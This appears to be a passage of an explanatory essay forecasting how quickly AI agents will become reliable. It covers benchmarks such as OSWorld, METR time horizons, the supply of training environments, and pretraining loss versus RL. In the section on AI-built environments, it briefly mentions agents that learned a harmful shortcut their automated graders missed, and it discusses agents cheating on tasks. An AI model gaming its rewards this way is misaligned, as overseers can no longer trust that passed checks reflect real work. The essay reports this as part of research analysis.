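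Patel also considered that models, which were already good at programming web pages, might build millions of simple interfaces to practise on. But he expected any such method to take years of engineering. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out almost two years after GPT-4, although its basic idea of training on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers seems simple in hindsight. Computer use looked harder to him because there was less data and the kind of input was unfamiliar.

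He based his date on an analogy with language models. He compared computer use in 2025 to GPT-2 and thought that doing taxes would require the equivalent of GPT-4, which arrived four years after GPT-2. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but no agent that could handle a week-long project from start to finish. He also acknowledged that text might already teach models a lot about how interfaces work, and that RL might need less data than he assumed. If either is true, the lack of a collection of action data matters much less.

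### What agents could do by late 2026

Agents have improved quickly on the standard test of desktop tasks, OSWorld-Verified. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, scored 43.9% in the tutorial experiments described earlier. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and the best agent system had reached 90.2%. People score 72.4%, according to gentic.news.

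Doing a company's taxes more closely resembles OSWorld 2.0, a newer test made up of long workflows across websites and professional programs. Each workflow has several checkpoints, and an agent gets partial credit for those it passes, so its score can be much higher than the share of workflows it finishes. If a workflow had five independent checkpoints and an agent passed each one 85% of the time, it would finish the workflow in 44% of its attempts. The table uses results collected by Steel.dev.

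| Agent | Partial credit | Workflows fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading for its run, and OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline. But in both rows with a figure for complete workflows, the agent finished fewer than half of them.

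The strongest models of November have the same weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

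Douglas and Bricken were therefore right about the direction of progress, but they probably expected agents to become reliable too soon. With less than a month of 2026 left, agents can do many of the individual steps in a tax return, but someone would still have to check the result. None of these tests includes the exact task Douglas and Bricken described, which also depends on other people answering emails.

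It is too early to judge Patel's forecast of 2028, but he underestimated how useful agents would become before then. Fortune (2026) quotes Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that computer use has gone from an aspiration in training to "bringing real value to people every day". Glaese was promoting a new product, but benchmark scores have also improved. OpenAI's best partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 49.5% with GPT-5.5 to 72.6% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). If progress continues at anything like this pace, Patel's forecast will prove cautious.

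His argument about long rollouts has held up in part. Yutori lists partial scores for Claude Opus 4.7 of 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500, so some agents need very long attempts. But attempts are getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task for the new model, compared with about 75 for its predecessor. Even at 40 minutes each, 64 attempts at one task add up to about 43 hours of agent time.

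Agents passed the human score on OSWorld-Verified without a ready-made collection of action data. This could mean that they needed less action data than Patel thought, or that developers paid for the missing data. OpenAI writes that it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which fits the second explanation, but it doesn't say how much data this involved.

### Greenblatt's case that better environments are already in the trend

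Some people expected progress to jump once developers replaced their poor RL environments with good ones. Mechanize wrote of a coming "GPT-3 moment" for RL, in which training on a huge variety of environments would produce general skills. In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that such a jump was unlikely. Developers had been acquiring better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so the trend that forecasters were extending already reflected these improvements. He expected further improvements to keep progress on that trend rather than raise it above the trend.

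Greenblatt attributes steady AI progress to many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people who made it. Together they produce a fairly straight trend, which would flatten without new advances. A developer that moves staff from other research to work on environments therefore gives up whatever that research would have produced.

Greenblatt allowed that progress could beat the trend in several ways. If developers had so far got almost none of the value of good environments, a sudden improvement could do it, but the public evidence didn't support this. Developers might also stop making mistakes in their largest training runs. Greenblatt expected little from this, because even a fourfold gain in effective computing power is worth only about half a year of progress. Finally, there could be a very large breakthrough. Greenblatt counted perhaps two in about 20 years: the success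 of large neural networks in 2012 and the first GPT models. At a rate of one per decade, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 26%.

Progress has since sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. This is a different cause from the one in the argument about environments, so it doesn't directly refute that argument, but the two causes overlap because building environments is part of AI research.

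*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company had one such speedup, so Anthropic's may simply be the delayed effect of large-scale RL on reasoning. If so, a company's progress can jump when it first uses RL on a large scale. The recent pace would then be weaker evidence of further acceleration, since a company can make this change only once.

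### When AI could build environments without much help

Greenblatt also considered that models might build their own training environments. Human engineers need perhaps a few days to build a good new class of environments. Greenblatt therefore guessed that a model would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take humans at least 24 hours before it could do most of this work alone, and expected models to reach that level in about three years, or late 2028.

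The figures in the table are METR time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the model runs. The first four figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, an article on METR's November update.

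| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

METR's main figures are for 50% reliability, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. For GPT-5, METR originally reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Getting from 25 minutes to 24 hours takes almost six doublings, so Greenblatt's three-year forecast implied a doubling about every six months. Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has grown at that rate since GPT-5 and continues to, it will reach 24 hours around May 2027, more than a year earlier than Greenblatt expected.

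This date is uncertain, partly because the measurements are. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left little evidence of its limit. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), still say capabilities are getting harder to measure.

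METR's tasks are also easier to specify and check than most work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts that extend METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On OpenAI's real work, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Building an environment involves both easily checked work and work that is harder to check. A computer can check whether a copied expense system runs and passes its tests. Deciding whether a task resembles real accounting, or whether an agent could cheat on it, takes a kind of judgment at which models are still worse than people.

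The earlier experiments with AI-built environments show the same division. Models could make many coding tasks and repair many generated websites because programs checked the results, but such checks would not have caught the harmful shortcut that Kabra and colleagues' agents learned. AI can therefore already supply many environments that programs can check, well before it reaches Greenblatt's threshold. Greenblatt similarly expected AI to take over more of the work gradually, without a sudden takeoff at 24 hours.

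### Whether developers have to teach every skill separately

Forecasts also depend on how far training in one kind of work carries over to others. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel takes it as evidence of limited carryover that developers were paying for environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, since people don't rehearse every program they might need. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers encoded specialists' knowledge piece by piece.

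One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at every company. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a standard problem and a model could easily learn it. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will build a training pipeline for every such task.

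Bricken, by contrast, had said in the interview that he thought data on office tasks was so easy to collect that AI would automate them within five years even if progress in AI otherwise stopped. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Meta's trouble recording its own employees suggests that such data is harder to collect than Bricken assumed, at least for a company that needs its staff's cooperation.

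The purchases are weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A developer that expects models to learn on the job in three years still has products to sell this year, and an Excel environment may pay for itself before then. Benchmark results are more direct evidence. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models and used RL more heavily. The fourth, WeirdML V2, did not. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hadn't focused on this kind of setting. If so, the result is a sign of limited transfer even within programming, although it is only one benchmark.

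For now, forecasters can't calculate how fast RL will improve agents in a new field. Patel points out that pretraining has followed a regular trend over many orders of magnitude of computing power, while no one has published a well-fitted trend for RL on checkable tasks. Forecasters who expect RL to progress as smoothly as pretraining are therefore making an assumption.

### How the source of data would affect the pace

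A fixed collection of recordings can run out. Patel writes that the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. The scaling laws for imitation described earlier imply that the best amount of training data would then grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 a year. A developer that already used a tenth of the suitable screen video would be using all of it in about two and a half to five years. New uploads would extend this, but they would add little for kinds of work that few people film.

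Environments built by people don't run out in this way, but their number depends on spending and the supply of experts who can check them. People also build them one field at a time, and a thousand accounting tasks may do little to help an agent work in a hospital. A forecast of overall spending therefore doesn't show which jobs agents will learn next.

If models build the environments, their supply can grow faster as the models improve. A better model writes more usable tasks, which train a better model. This can continue only if the model can tell good tasks from bad ones and the new tasks teach something that the old ones didn't.

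An invented example shows how much these differences might matter. Suppose failures fall in proportion to the number of useful tasks raised to the power −0.3:

failures left = (tasks now / tasks at the start)^(−0.3)

Tripling the number of tasks then reduces failures to 72% of their original level, and multiplying it by 100 reduces them to 25%. The growth rates in the table are also invented. In the first row, recordings double the supply once and then run out. In the second, spending triples the supply every year. In the third, automation increases the supply at the same rate at first, then faster.

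| Source of new tasks | Supply after 1, 2 and 3 years | Failures left after 1, 2 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recordings | 2, 2 and 2 times | 81%, 81% and 81% |
| Environments built by people | 3, 9 and 27 times | 72%, 52% and 37% |
| Automated environments | 3, 15 and 100 times | 72%, 44% and 25% |

After three years, automation has supplied almost four times as many tasks as people have, but the agent fails only about a third less often than it would with the human-built tasks. In this example, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the supply of data and still be roughly right about performance. If only a tenth of the automated tasks are useful, however, the 100-fold supply is effectively tenfold and leaves 50% of the failures, more than the human-built environments leave.

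The example also shows why reliability could take much longer than good average performance. An agent that fails at 60% of long workflows would fail at 15% after training on 100 times as many tasks. To fail at 5%, it would need about 4,000 times the original number. At the prices they pay per task, developers could not afford to have people write that many, so in this example reliable agents would require automated task writing, a better exponent or a model that needs fewer tasks to begin with.

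The exponent could easily be different. It would be closer to zero if new tasks mostly repeated old ones, and the curve might be steeper in a field where many failures have the same cause.

### Whether better pretraining reduces the need for action data

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives evidence on how fast the company's pretrained models are improving. He uses log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower value means better prediction. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve major open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the change from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct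 token from 40% to 47%.

METR fitted two straight lines to loss data from 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.7 to 0.68. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

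Pachocki describes RL as drawing out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. On this view, faster pretraining progress should make action data less of a limit, plausibly because a better pretrained model succeeds at least occasionally on more tasks, which gives RL more to learn from. In the earlier calculation for groups of eight attempts, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% yields about seven times as many useful comparisons from the same tasks.

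The history of OpenAI's models shows that training after pretraining can also do a great deal by itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
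| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The almost identical losses fit the previous section's report that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o. RL and longer reasoning raised the score by 22 points with hardly any change in loss, while GPT-4.5, with better pretraining, gained only 10. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training, so better pretraining did not remove the need for RL tasks in that period.

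Whether the faster improvement of 2026 will change this depends partly on its cause. Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If that is right, the new rate may not last. Zvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small amount of test data.

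The improvement in loss has also not yet appeared as a similar break in two broad capability indexes. On 5 December, METR hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that predicts single tokens better wouldn't necessarily gain as much when it writes out long reasoning. This matters for agents because a long task consists of thousands of tokens and many actions, while pretraining loss measures prediction one token at a time.

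Developers may have some choice between better pretraining and more practice. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss to slow the development of dangerous systems. Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), answers that this loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. According to IT之家, he warned that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on RL. Demand for environments would then rise, and flawed graders would do more damage.
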